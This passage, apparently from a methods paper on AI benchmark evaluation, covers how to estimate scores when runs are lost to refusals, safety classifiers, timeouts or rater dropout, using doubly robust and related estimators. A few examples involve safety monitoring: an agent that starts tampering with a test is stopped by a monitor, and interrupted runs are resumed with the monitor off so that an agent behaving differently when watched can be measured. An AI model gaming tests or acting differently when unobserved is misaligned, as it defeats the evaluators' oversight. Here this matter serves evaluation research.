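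Rewording the prompt may also fail to produce the missing answers. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1,122 cases from RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms. It refused 1,115 of them. The original prompt had cast the model as a clinical decision support system, so the researchers retried the refused cases with a neutral prompt. The model answered 104 of them, and the other 1,011 still have no score. It put the correct diagnosis first in 39.4% of the 104 cases, while three other models did so in 20.9% to 27.7% of the full set. Okonkwo and colleagues caution that the 104 cases are self-selected and don't close the gap with the other models.

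For timeouts, evaluators have to state how much extra time they mean. Buchanan and colleagues found that raising the time limit removed most of the gap between two harnesses on Terminal-Bench, so the value of "success with more time" can depend on the limit.

A doubly robust estimator assigns each stopped run the average score of completed runs with the same covariates, whatever the evaluators mean by "without the stop" and even if they haven't defined it. If they cannot describe an experiment that would reveal the missing score, they cannot tell whether the estimate is right.

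### Comparing models that complete different tasks

The success rate among completed runs is simple for one model but misleading for comparing models. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222. Its accuracy was 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the 1,051 it answered. GPT-5 refused none and scored 96.0% on all 1,273. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or exceeds every other model once they exclude its refusals.

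That comparison is between Fable 5's accuracy on the 1,051 questions it answered and GPT-5's accuracy on all 1,273. Step 1 of the exam, which covers basic science, accounted for 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones, so the refused questions were not a random sample. Okonkwo and colleagues report that all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Fable 5 gave only 36 wrong answers, so it must have refused at least 179 of those 215. GPT-5 therefore got between 179 and 222 of the refused questions right, which puts its accuracy on the other 1,051 between 95.1% and 99.2%. Fable 5's 96.6% is within that range, so these figures do not show which model is better on the questions that both answered.

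*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) offers a general solution to this kind of problem. It groups patients into "principal strata" by what would happen to them under each treatment, then compares treatments within a stratum. For example, a trial of two cancer drugs might compare later quality of life only among patients who would survive on either drug. Comparing the survivors in one arm with the survivors in the other would be a mistake, because the more effective drug may keep sicker patients alive. E9(R1) similarly warns against treating patients who happened to avoid an event as a principal stratum.

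A patient in a standard trial takes only one of the drugs, so nobody can see who belongs to which group, and estimates depend on strong assumptions. AI evaluators, however, can give every task to both models. If each model's refusals depend only on the prompt, the tasks that both complete are a principal stratum that evaluators can list, and they can score both models on those tasks with no missing data. Okonkwo and colleagues could make this comparison with the answers they already have.

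The set of tasks that both models complete is harder to define when a model may complete a task on one attempt and refuse or time out on the next. Repeated runs give each model's chance of completing the task, but they don't show whether the runs one model completed were like those the other completed. Even a well-defined set leaves out tasks that one of the models always refuses, so it can't support conclusions about those tasks.

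### What current scoring rules estimate

Benchmarks usually define what they estimate through a scoring rule, often without stating it. *JMed48k* counts every missing answer as wrong, so every model is scored on the same 12,484 questions. This rule estimates how often a model succeeds as deployed, but it also counts server errors and provider timeouts as wrong answers. The score therefore depends partly on the reliability of the testing software, and a model would score lower if its provider had technical problems during testing.

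*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, grades only the agent's final answer. All 119 runs that reached the 100-step limit failed, and all came from two Grok models, which often wasted steps on formatting errors. Together, the two models succeeded in about 23.7% of 876 runs. Dropping the 119 runs would raise their success rate to 27.5%, about the same as GPT-5.1's 27.4%, by removing the penalty for one of their main weaknesses.

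*GYROval* excludes refusals, so its score is a mean among answered items. Each question offers two legitimate courses of action that represent opposite cultural values, and the score is the share of answers on one side. Scoring a refusal as 0 would count it as a choice of the opposite value. Excluding refusals is reasonable because the questions have no correct answer, and success as deployed makes no sense without one. But if a model refuses mainly on topics where it would lean one way, the remaining answers will not represent its leanings across the whole questionnaire.

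Other benchmarks rerun. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyday Bench*, test agents on 77 everyday digital tasks and allow 3,000 seconds per turn. They exclude any attempt that a timeout or execution failure interrupts, then retry until one attempt runs cleanly to the end. Every task ends up with a score, so the data look complete. For a given task, however, the chance that this score is a success is

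$$\frac{P(\text{finishes and succeeds})}{P(\text{finishes})} = P(Y=1 \mid R=1,\ \text{task})$$

where R = 1 now means that an attempt finishes. This is the mean score of observed runs, m₁(X), with the exact task as X. Averaged over tasks, it is also the limit of a doubly robust estimator that adjusts for the task. Rerunning gives every task equal weight, as good propensity weights would, but it leaves any selection *within* a task untouched.

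Suppose an agent has two approaches to a task and uses each half the time. The direct approach always finishes within the time limit and succeeds 80% of the time. The slow approach finishes within the limit in a quarter of attempts, and 40% of those succeed.

| Per 1,000 attempts | Finish in time | Succeed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct approach (500) | 500 | 400 |
| Slow approach (500) | 125 | 50 |
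| All (1,000) | 625 | 450 |

A user who makes one attempt succeeds 45% of the time. An evaluator who reruns each timeout until an attempt finishes will record a 72% success rate, because 450 of the 625 finished attempts succeed. If the slow approach would still succeed 40% of the time without a time limit, the success rate with ample time is 60%. The rerun score is higher than both the 45% and the 60%. In an extreme case, an agent that solves a task quickly in one attempt out of ten and otherwise loops until the limit would score 100% with reruns.

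Rerunning does suit the narrower question of how good the work is when the agent delivers it, which is close to what Huang and colleagues set out to study. If evaluators also publish how many attempts each task took, readers can recover the score that counts unfinished attempts as failures. In the example, 62.5% of attempts finish, so that score is 0.625 × 72% = 45%.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this selection by rerunning only after faults outside the agent. Its agents have eight hours to speed up a scientific program, and the score is the share of running time saved. If the infrastructure or the model's API fails, a run chosen in advance replaces the lost one. If the agent runs out of time or memory, the result stands. The benchmark therefore uses a different strategy for each kind of event. The replacement runs are unbiased if outages are unrelated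 to how a run is going.

Safety stops count as failures on the same benchmark. Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks. It scored 59.4% with those runs counted as zero and 65.6% on the other 29. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first with 67.4%. The order reverses under the geometric mean speed-up, which was 3.94 times the original speed for Opus 5.5 and 3.83 for Sonnet 5.5, so the choice of summary measure is also part of the target. A stopped run counts the same as a program that is no faster under both measures, but large speed-ups have more effect on the geometric mean. Going from 10 to 20 times the original speed doubles the speed-up but raises the share of time saved only from 90% to 95%.

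In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between agent errors and infrastructure faults but do not replace lost runs. They count agent errors as failures in the score, while infrastructure faults lower a separate coverage figure, the share of planned runs with a result. Coverage was 100% in their main evaluation, so the distinction did not affect the results.

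### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that screened prompts for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a prompt, evaluators who used the API got a refusal unless they had enabled a fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the fallback was automatic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had produced an answer.

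Evaluators chose different targets for Claude Fable 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the firm used the fallback because the model refused often, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published scores that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback, at 93.18%, and 94th without it, at 55.56%. Artificial Analysis published only blended scores. Fable 5 led its Intelligence Index with 64.9, and Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks. For Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, evaluators separated "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 did alone, from tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.

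The table compares the targets on three benchmarks. Figures in italics are not published scores but follow from them by arithmetic.

| Benchmark | Refusals as failures | Completed by Fable 5 alone | With Opus 4.8 as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | 55.56% | *89% to 100%* | 93.18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | *44% to 53%* | *48% to 58%* | 53% |
| Agents' Last Exam | *about 19%* | 22.8% | 22.0% |

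The two published scores for GPQA Diamond differ by 37.6 points, which is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the score of 93.18%. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions and at most 44.4%, since it answered 55.56% of them correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. A reader who sees only one of the scores might think Fable 5 was bad at science (from 55.56%) or credit it with answers it never gave (from 93.18%).

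Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The score in a single subject can change much more than the overall average does.

Blended scores also understate the difference between a model and its own fallback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Fable 5 triggered its safeguards on 9% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 answered those instead. Fable 5's blended score was more than 7 points above that of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the diverted tasks as the fallback and on its own, the whole lead came from the other 91% of tasks, where it was closer to 8 points. Drug trials that use the treatment-policy strategy have the same problem when patients in both arms switch to the same rescue medicine.

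In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on untouched tasks and 17.6% on diverted ones. The two groups contain different tasks, and Fable 5 did part of the work on some diverted tasks before the switch, so the 5.2-point gap does not measure how much the safeguards lowered the pass rate. Opus 4.8 alone had a pass rate of 15.8% in the comparison with untouched tasks, so 17.6% may even be a good result for it. The pass rates also imply that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, whereas *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a refusal rate of about 35%, presumably because the two percentages measure different things.

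None of these evaluators reported success without stops, which is the quantity a doubly robust estimator would target. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw refusal rates near 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. That leaves almost no answers to learn from in those subjects, so positivity fails there. Any estimate for biology would have to extrapolate from physics or law.

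The article also questions whether success without stops is the right target, since it describes a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot use. But success as deployed can change whenever Anthropic retunes the classifiers. For example, after withdrawing Fable 5, Anthropic restored access on July 1 with added safeguards, and the benchmark company Mercor retested it on APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the success rate fell from 69.7% to 50.3% on debugging tasks, but only from 61.3% to 59.3% on integration tasks. Mercor attributes the drops to the added safeguards. A score for the system as deployed applies to only one version of the safeguards, so evaluators should record that version along with the model's name.

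## When recorded causes or planned sampling restore the guarantee

If stops depend on how a run was going, a doubly robust estimate of the success rate without stops is biased when it adjusts only for the task and the harness. But a stopped run usually leaves a partial transcript, which sometimes contains whatever made the stop more likely. Evaluators can then make MAR plausible again by comparing runs that looked alike at the same point. They can also choose at random which scores to collect, so they know the propensities and don't have to model them.

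### Comparing runs at the same checkpoint

Evaluators can't simply add the transcript to the covariates X. Complete transcripts come from runs that finished and truncated ones from runs that stopped, so the probability of a score given the whole transcript is either 1 or 0, and positivity fails. (Missing verdicts from a grader are different. Every run then has a complete transcript, and features of it can go straight into X.)

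The solution is to record the state of each run at a series of checkpoints, numbered 0 to K. Let H_t be the record up to checkpoint t. H_0 is just X, and H_K is the full record, including the score. Let R_t be 1 if the run got as far as checkpoint t, so that R_K is the observation indicator R. Scores are *sequentially missing at random* if

$$P(R_t=1 \mid R_{t-1}=1, H_K) = P(R_t=1 \mid R_{t-1}=1, H_{t-1})$$

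This means that two runs with the same record so far have the same chance of reaching the next checkpoint, regardless of how they would have turned out.

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 equally difficult tasks. Network faults end 200 runs before the only intermediate checkpoint, regardless of how well they were going. At the checkpoint, 480 of the remaining 800 runs are on track and 320 are stuck. Of the runs on track, 90% finish, compared with 30% of the stuck ones.

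| State at the checkpoint | Runs that reached it | Finished runs | Successes | Success rate among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 480 | 432 | 378 | 0.875 |
| Stuck | 320 | 96 | 18 | 0.188 |
| All | 800 | 528 | 396 | 0.750 |

The tasks are equally difficult, so a doubly robust estimator that uses only X gives 0.750. If stops are sequentially MAR, the finished runs in each row are representative of all runs in that row, so the true mean is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.600.

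The doubly robust estimator for this setting starts with a prediction for every run and updates it at each checkpoint the run reaches:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_0(H_{i0}) + \sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{R_{it}}{\hat\lambda_{i1}\cdots\hat\lambda_{it}}\Big(\hat m_t(H_{it})-\hat m_{t-1}(H_{i,t-1})\Big)\right]$$

Here λ̂_t is the estimated chance of getting from checkpoint t − 1 to checkpoint t, m̂_t is the predicted score given the record up to t, and m̂_K is the actual score. With K = 1 this is the ordinary doubly robust formula. An analyst would compute it as follows:

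1. For each checkpoint, take the runs that reached it and model their chance of reaching the next one.
2. Using the finished runs, fit a model that predicts the score from the record up to the last checkpoint before the end.
3. Apply that model to every run that reached this checkpoint, including those that stopped afterwards. Treat the predictions as outcomes when fitting the model for the checkpoint before.
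4. Repeat step 3 back to the start, then put everything into the formula.

The estimate is consistent if all the models of continuing are correct or all the outcome models are. In the example, suppose the outcome models wrongly predict 0.750 for every run. Among finished runs, the on-track ones have 54 more successes than predicted and the stuck ones have 54 fewer. An on-track run had a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of finishing, and a stuck run had a 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 chance. Dividing each difference by the corresponding chance gives +75 and −225. These add up to −150, which, averaged over all 1,000 runs, lowers the estimate by 0.150 to the correct 0.600.

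Medical statisticians use the same structure for patients who drop out between visits. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* describes a version that has the same double robustness across visits and includes a parameter for dropout that still depends on the missing outcome.

### What to record at each checkpoint

A feature of the partial transcript reduces bias only if it is related to both stopping and success. The causes of missing scores suggest several candidates:

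| Feature | Stops it could help explain |
|---|---|
| Subgoals reached, tests passed | Any stop that is more likely when a run is going badly or well |
| Steps, tokens and minutes used | Safeguards that may trigger at any step, outages during long runs |
| Memory in use, packages installed | Container crashes |
| Errors so far, repeated commands | Loops that use up the token budget |
| Topics mentioned, files opened | Safeguards that react to content |

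The step count alone is enough in an earlier example, where a safeguard had a 1% chance of ending the run at every step. Successful runs tended to be shorter, so scores were MNAR given the task, but they are sequentially MAR because every run still going at a given step has the same chance of continuing. A finished run of 50 steps gets a weight of 1/0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.7, and one of 150 steps gets about 4.5.

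Evaluators should also log why each run stopped. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when a classifier blocks an API request, the API returns a reason for the refusal with a structured category. This category can't serve as a covariate, since finished runs don't have one. But evaluators can use it to fit a separate model for each cause and to judge separately whether each cause is sequentially MAR. They might be confident that outages are and much less confident about safeguards.

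Some stops shouldn't go into the models of continuing. Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman (2017), in *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death*, point out that when analyses of ageing studies don't separate death from dropout, they typically describe a hypothetical cohort in which nobody can die. Similarly, an analysis that treats timeouts like outages describes an agent with no time limit, which is wrong if the target is success within the limit.

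### Where the partial transcript is not enough

Sequential MAR fails if the record omits what triggered the stop, which is a serious limitation in safety evaluations. A safeguard may withhold the output that triggered it, so the transcript ends one step too early. Suppose two runs have identical transcripts up to step 30. At step 31, one agent starts tampering with a test and a monitor ends the run, while the other agent continues the task. No feature from the first 30 steps distinguishes the two runs.

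Positivity can also fail partway through a run. If every run still going at five hours has to stop, no finished run shows what would have happened at six. The outcome model then has to extrapolate from runs that finished sooner, and more frequent checkpoints wouldn't help.

In long runs, small errors in the estimated chance of continuing become large errors in the weights, because the chances multiply across steps. Suppose the true chance is 98% per step and the model estimates 97%. Over 50 steps, the true probability of finishing is 36% but the model's estimate is 22%, so finished runs get weights that are 67% too large. *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout* covers this problem in medical studies and notes that weights from a standard fitted dropout model can be unstable, especially if the model is wrong. In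 earlier work, weights that balance the covariates directly have had smaller errors.

Even with a detailed record, evaluators can't test sequential MAR from the runs they have, for the same reason they can't test ordinary MAR.

### Missing ratings in conversations

Zeng and colleagues use sequential MAR for human ratings of AI answers. A user may rate the second answer in a conversation, skip the third and rate the fourth. They assume that whether an answer gets a rating does not depend on what the rating would be, given the user's characteristics and the history so far. That history includes the earlier messages, which of them were rated, and their ratings. Since a skipped rating doesn't end the conversation, each answer needs only one propensity rather than a product of propensities across answers.

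The history gets longer with every message, and there are few very long conversations to learn from. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the history with a summary S of fixed length and use the ordinary doubly robust formula with S among the covariates. For conversations, they suggest an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. The summary has to keep everything in the history that affects either the expected rating or the chance of getting one. An embedding of the messages might not, because it leaves out the user's earlier ratings, and someone who has already given three low ratings may stop rating altogether.

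Answers within a conversation also resemble one another, which affects the standard error. If φ̂ is the doubly robust contribution of one answer and conversation g contains n_g answers, their variance estimate is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat\mu_{DR}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\left[\Big(\sum_{i}\hat\varphi_{gi}\Big)^2 - n_g^2\,\hat\mu_{DR}^2\right]$$

The standard error calculation adds up the contributions within each conversation before squaring, so answers that err in the same direction count as shared error. In the extreme case where ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give identical results within each task, the correct standard error is about 3.2 times as large as one that assumes 1,000 independent runs.

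Zeng and colleagues tested the method on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and annotated. It had 9,808 conversation trees (a prompt with its branching replies) and 81,937 messages, with ratings for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid some of the ratings and tried to estimate the averages of the complete set. When the hiding depended only on the current message and the language, the plain averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and their confidence intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer to the true values. For humour, the interval that assumed independent messages still missed the true average, but the cluster-robust interval included it.

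In a second test, the hiding depended on the conversation history. Adjustment brought the estimates closer to the truth for quality, humour and toxicity, but not clearly for creativity. Bootstrap intervals that allowed for dependence within conversations were at least 10% wider and took about 20 hours to compute per type of rating on a 12-core machine.

In both tests, Zeng and colleagues chose which ratings to hide using a logistic formula whose inputs were the same embeddings they later used for adjustment, so MAR held by construction. The results support the estimator and its standard errors when MAR holds, but they don't show why real users skip ratings.

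### Raters who drop out

The people who rate AI outputs may differ from the people who will use the system, and some raters quit or fail attention checks. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for both problems at once. They have a source sample with some human ratings and a target sample with none. For both samples, a language model also supplies a "persona" rating Ŷ, its guess at how a person with given characteristics would rate the text. In the notation used here, the estimator is

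$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{target}}\hat m(X_i,\hat Y_i) + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{source}}\frac{R_j\,\hat\omega(X_j)}{\hat\pi(X_j)}\Big(Y_j-\hat m(X_j,\hat Y_j)\Big)$$

X covers both the rater and the text. The propensity π̂ is the chance that a rater completes the rating, and ω̂ measures how much more common such a rater and text are in the target than in the source. The persona rating is another input to the outcome model, so an inaccurate persona rating doesn't bias the result if the weights are right.

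The weight is a ratio of two estimates, and it is unstable when X contains features of text. Guerdan and colleagues therefore prefer a version that learns the ratio ω/π directly, by minimising a loss function whose solution is that ratio.

The researchers tested the estimators on three datasets. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, with helpfulness ratings from GPT-5 standing in for human ratings. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness. They simulated dropout and varied its rate, the difference between the populations and the quality of the persona ratings. The table gives the average share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true mean.

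| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| RePPI | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust, ω and π estimated separately | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust, ratio learned directly | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

PPI++ and RePPI are variants of prediction-powered inference that adjust how much the estimate relies on the predictions. Both assume that labels are missing completely at random, and the experiment was designed to violate that assumption. The averages combine the effects of dropout and of differences between the populations, so they do not show how much of the failure came from dropout alone. The standard doubly robust estimator did worse than RePPI on DICES, so double robustness was not enough without stable weights.

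The method assumes that, given the recorded features, ratings have the same distribution in the source and target populations, and that whether a rating is completed does not depend on what it would be. The recorded features may not be enough to make either assumption true. For example, two raters of the same age, gender and education may read the same abusive message, and the one who finds it more harmful may be the one who quits. The true dropout rates were 15.4% in DICES, where the dropouts were raters who failed attention checks, and 6.9% in PRISM, but the experiment could not show whether those raters would have given different ratings.

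### Grading a random subsample

Evaluators do not need this assumption if they choose at random which outputs people will grade. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes that a language model rate every output and human experts rate a random subset. The propensity is then known by design, as in prediction-powered inference with randomly chosen labels, so poor automated ratings don't bias the estimate. Kim contrasts this with the common practice of checking that a model grader agrees with experts on a small sample and then discarding the experts' ratings.

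The automated ratings determine how many human grades are necessary. Suppose n\* human grades would give the desired precision without any help from a model. If N outputs have automated ratings, and these explain a share ρ² of the variance in human grades, rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human grades needed:

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

With n\* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, evaluators need 93 human grades if they have 400 outputs and 65 if they have 2,000. The number of human grades never falls below n\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, because automated ratings cannot replace the variation in human grades that they do not predict. If ρ² is zero, evaluators still need 200 human grades.

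The chance that a human grades an output can also vary between outputs, as long as evaluators know it. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for 500 outputs of one type and 0.3 for 500 of another. The smallest design that matches the precision of 200 human grades alone uses 33 grades on the first type and 61 on the second, a total of 94. A single sampling rate would need about 101. The reduction is modest, at most 12.9% in Kim's comparisons. A bad allocation can increase the total much more. A design that uses 150 grades on the first type, where predictions are better, needs 195 in total.

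*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators for this design when both the human and the automated verdicts are yes or no. PPI++ with the best tuning has the smallest possible variance in large samples. A traditional alternative, which estimates the automated grader's error rates and then inverts them, has a larger variance than even the original prediction-powered estimator.

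Kim's sample sizes depend on a guess at ρ² from a pilot study, and an optimistic guess leads to too few human grades. The design also assumes human grades are correct, even where experts disagree. Random selection only protects against gaps that the evaluators planned. If an expert skips a selected transcript because it is disturbing, the propensity is no longer known. An expert also can't say whether a run that stopped halfway would have succeeded.

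### Following up a random sample of the missing runs

When runs are missing scores for unplanned reasons, evaluators can borrow a survey method that Hansen and Hurwitz proposed in 1946 in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys*. Researchers mail questionnaires, then interview a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Interviews are expensive, but researchers only have to interview a fraction of the nonrespondents.

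In Case B, 635 of the 1,000 runs have scores, with 510 successes. The other 365 include 90 successes that nobody has seen, and the usual doubly robust estimate is 0.772 instead of 0.600. Suppose the evaluators now recover the scores of one in five missing runs, chosen at random within each level of difficulty. That means 18 easy runs, of which 8 should be successes, and 55 hard runs, of which 10 should be. Each of these 73 runs represents five, so the estimate is

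$$\frac{510 + 5\times 18}{1000} = 0.600$$

The number of successes in an actual sample would vary around 18, and a difference of one success would change the estimate by half a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.600 ± 0.044. Recovering all 365 scores would narrow it only to ± 0.030.

The follow-up works however strongly the original gaps depended on the score. Evaluators know the original indicator R for every run, so they can use it as a covariate. After the follow-up, runs with R = 1 have a score with certainty, and runs with R = 0 have one with probability 0.2, whatever the score is. The data are therefore MAR given X and R, and positivity holds.

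The outcome model can even be the misleading one from before. Fitted on the originally scored runs, it predicts 262.4 successes among the 365 missing runs, for a total of 772.4. It predicts 52.5 successes among the 73 follow-up runs, but only 18 succeeded. Subtracting five times that shortfall, or 172.4 successes, from the total gives 600 again. A better model, perhaps one based on the partial transcripts, would reduce the noise.

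The same comparison also tests MAR, which evaluators cannot do with the original data. If MAR held, the follow-up should have found about 52 successes. It found 18, a gap far too large for chance to explain.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used random samples for a similar check in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They adjusted a cheap automated grader to match trusted labels on one AI system's answers. They then collected trusted labels for a small random sample of each other system's answers, to test whether the adjusted scores were still right on average. The scores passed for three systems. For a fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful, they were 0.31 too high. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the check only compared the scores with another model's judgement.

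Their study also suggests that collecting new data can be better than reweighting old data. When they generated new answers and scored them with the adjusted grader, they ranked 94.4% of pairs of systems correctly. When they reweighted one system's existing answers to stand in for another's, they ranked only 47% correctly, even with stabilised weights. A doubly robust combination of the two approaches ranked 94.1% correctly, so including the old data did not improve accuracy.

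### What counts as a valid follow-up

A follow-up has to reveal the score that the missing run would have had. This is easiest when a grader refused or returned something unreadable, because the complete transcript still exists and a person can grade it. Evaluators can also have that person grade some already scored runs to check that the person and the original grader apply the same standard.

Starting the task again is riskier because the new attempt may go better than the missing one. Suppose success in Case B is random within each difficulty level. Fresh runs of all 365 tasks would then succeed at the agent's normal rates of 80% and 40%, giving 182 successes instead of the 90 in the missing runs, and the estimate would be 0.692. If success depends entirely on the task, fresh runs would repeat the missing results and the estimate would be 0.600. Most agents are probably somewhere in between.

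Evaluators can use fresh runs when the stop depended only on the prompt, or when an outage happened before the agent began. Otherwise, they should save the container's state and resume the interrupted run. If they can't, they can remove the cause of the missing scores, run a new random sample of *all* the tasks, and use only the new scores. That takes about 470 runs to match the precision of 73 valid follow-ups.

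Giving timed-out runs more time changes the task, so their new scores don't belong in an average with scores from the original limit. If the target is the agent's performance with eight hours, evaluators may also need to repeat the runs that finished within one hour, because an agent with more time might have chosen a different approach or checked its work. The same applies to memory limits.

For safeguards, the best follow-up uses the same model without the block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two models with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and is open only to vetted users. An evaluator with access to both could draw a random sample of the tasks blocked on Fable 5.1 and run them on Mythos 5.1. If the block came partway through a task, the evaluator could restore the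 container and let Mythos 5.1 continue from the partial transcript. Because the weights are identical, it should continue as Fable 5.1 would have without the block.

This answers only the question about success without stops. Some of the sampled tasks may fail again, because Mythos 5.1 keeps some safeguards and the model itself can refuse. If 10 of the 73 follow-ups in Case B failed, 50 of the 1,000 runs would be unrepresented, and evaluators would again have to make assumptions about them.

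Evaluators can check the substitution by running both versions on tasks that Fable 5.1 completes, where the scores should agree up to noise. For the earlier pair, Anthropic reported broadly comparable scores in areas where Fable 5's classifiers did not trigger. The version numbers must also match. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded pair in November, again with one underlying model, so Mythos 5.2 is not a valid stand-in for Fable 5.1.

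Follow-up can also correct the misbehaviour rate in the earlier safety example. A monitor interrupted 98 of 1,000 runs, 80 of which would have ended in misbehaviour, and the other 902 runs contained 20 cases. Suppose evaluators choose 49 of the interrupted runs at random and resume them in a sealed environment with the monitor switched off. They should find about 40 cases. Each counts twice because half of the interrupted runs were resumed, so the estimate is (20 + 80)/1,000, or 10%, compared with 2.2% among the uninterrupted runs. The agent must not be able to tell that the monitor is off, or it might behave differently than it would have in the original run.

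## Doubly robust estimators built for data missing not at random

Sometimes evaluators cannot recover any of the missing scores, and the partial transcripts do not explain why the runs stopped. Missingness then still depends on the score after every adjustment the evaluators can make. Statisticians have developed doubly robust estimators for this situation. These estimators explicitly model how strongly the score affects the chance of observing it, and they need extra information to estimate that strength.

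### The odds-ratio model

In Case B, a success on an easy task has a 90% chance of getting a score, or odds of 9 to 1. A failure on an easy task has a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. The *odds ratio of observation* is the odds for a success divided by the odds for a failure, so for easy tasks it is 9. On hard tasks the odds are 3 to 1 for a success and 1 to 3 for a failure, so the odds ratio is again 9.

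By Bayes' rule, the same number connects the scored runs with the unscored ones. Writing θ(X) for the odds ratio,

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid X,R=0)}{P(Y=0\mid X,R=0)}=\frac{1}{\theta(X)}\cdot\frac{P(Y=1\mid X,R=1)}{P(Y=0\mid X,R=1)}$$

The scored easy runs contain 360 successes and 50 failures, so their odds of success are 7.2. Dividing these odds by 9 gives 0.8, a success rate of 44.4%, or 40 successes among the 90 unscored easy runs. The scored hard runs have odds of 2. Dividing by 9 gives 0.22, a success rate of 18.2%, or 50 successes among the 275 unscored hard runs. Adding the 510 observed successes gives 600 in 1,000 runs, so the estimate equals the true mean of 0.600.

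For scores with more than two values, the model multiplies the observed distribution by a factor such as exp(−γy) and rescales it to sum to one. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*. A positive γ shifts the distribution of the missing scores toward low values. For scores of 0 and 1, γ is the logarithm of θ.

### What "doubly robust" now means

Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, build their estimator from three models:

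- a baseline outcome model, which describes the scored runs at each X;
- a baseline propensity model, which gives the chance that a run with Y = 0 gets a score at each X;
- an odds-ratio model.

The outcome model and the odds ratio together give m̂₀(X), the predicted mean score of the *unscored* runs. The baseline propensity and the odds ratio give π̂(X, Y), the chance of a score for a run with that X and that Y. The estimator then has a familiar form:

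$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_0(X_i)+\frac{R_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat m_0(X_i)\big)}{\hat\pi(X_i,Y_i)}\right]$$

The weight depends on Y, but the formula uses it only for scored runs, where Y is known.

If the odds ratio and the baseline propensity are both right, then the weights are correct and the weighted errors cancel any error in the predictions, as they do under MAR.

Now suppose the odds ratio and the outcome model are right, but the baseline propensity is wrong. If b(X) is the modelled odds that a failure gets a score, the weight splits into two parts:

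$$\frac{1}{\hat\pi(X,Y)}=1+\frac{1}{b(X)\,\theta(X)^{Y}}$$

The 1 replaces each scored run's prediction with its actual score, so the formula adds up actual scores for the scored runs and correct predictions for the others. The remaining part should contribute nothing. On the easy runs of Case B, it is 1/b times (360 × 0.556/9 − 50 × 0.444), or 1/b times (22.2 − 22.2), which is zero even if b is wrong.

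The table shows what happens to Case B when parts of the model ignore difficulty or the analyst assumes MAR.

| Modelled success rate of scored runs (easy, hard) | Modelled chance that a failure gets a score (easy, hard) | Odds ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
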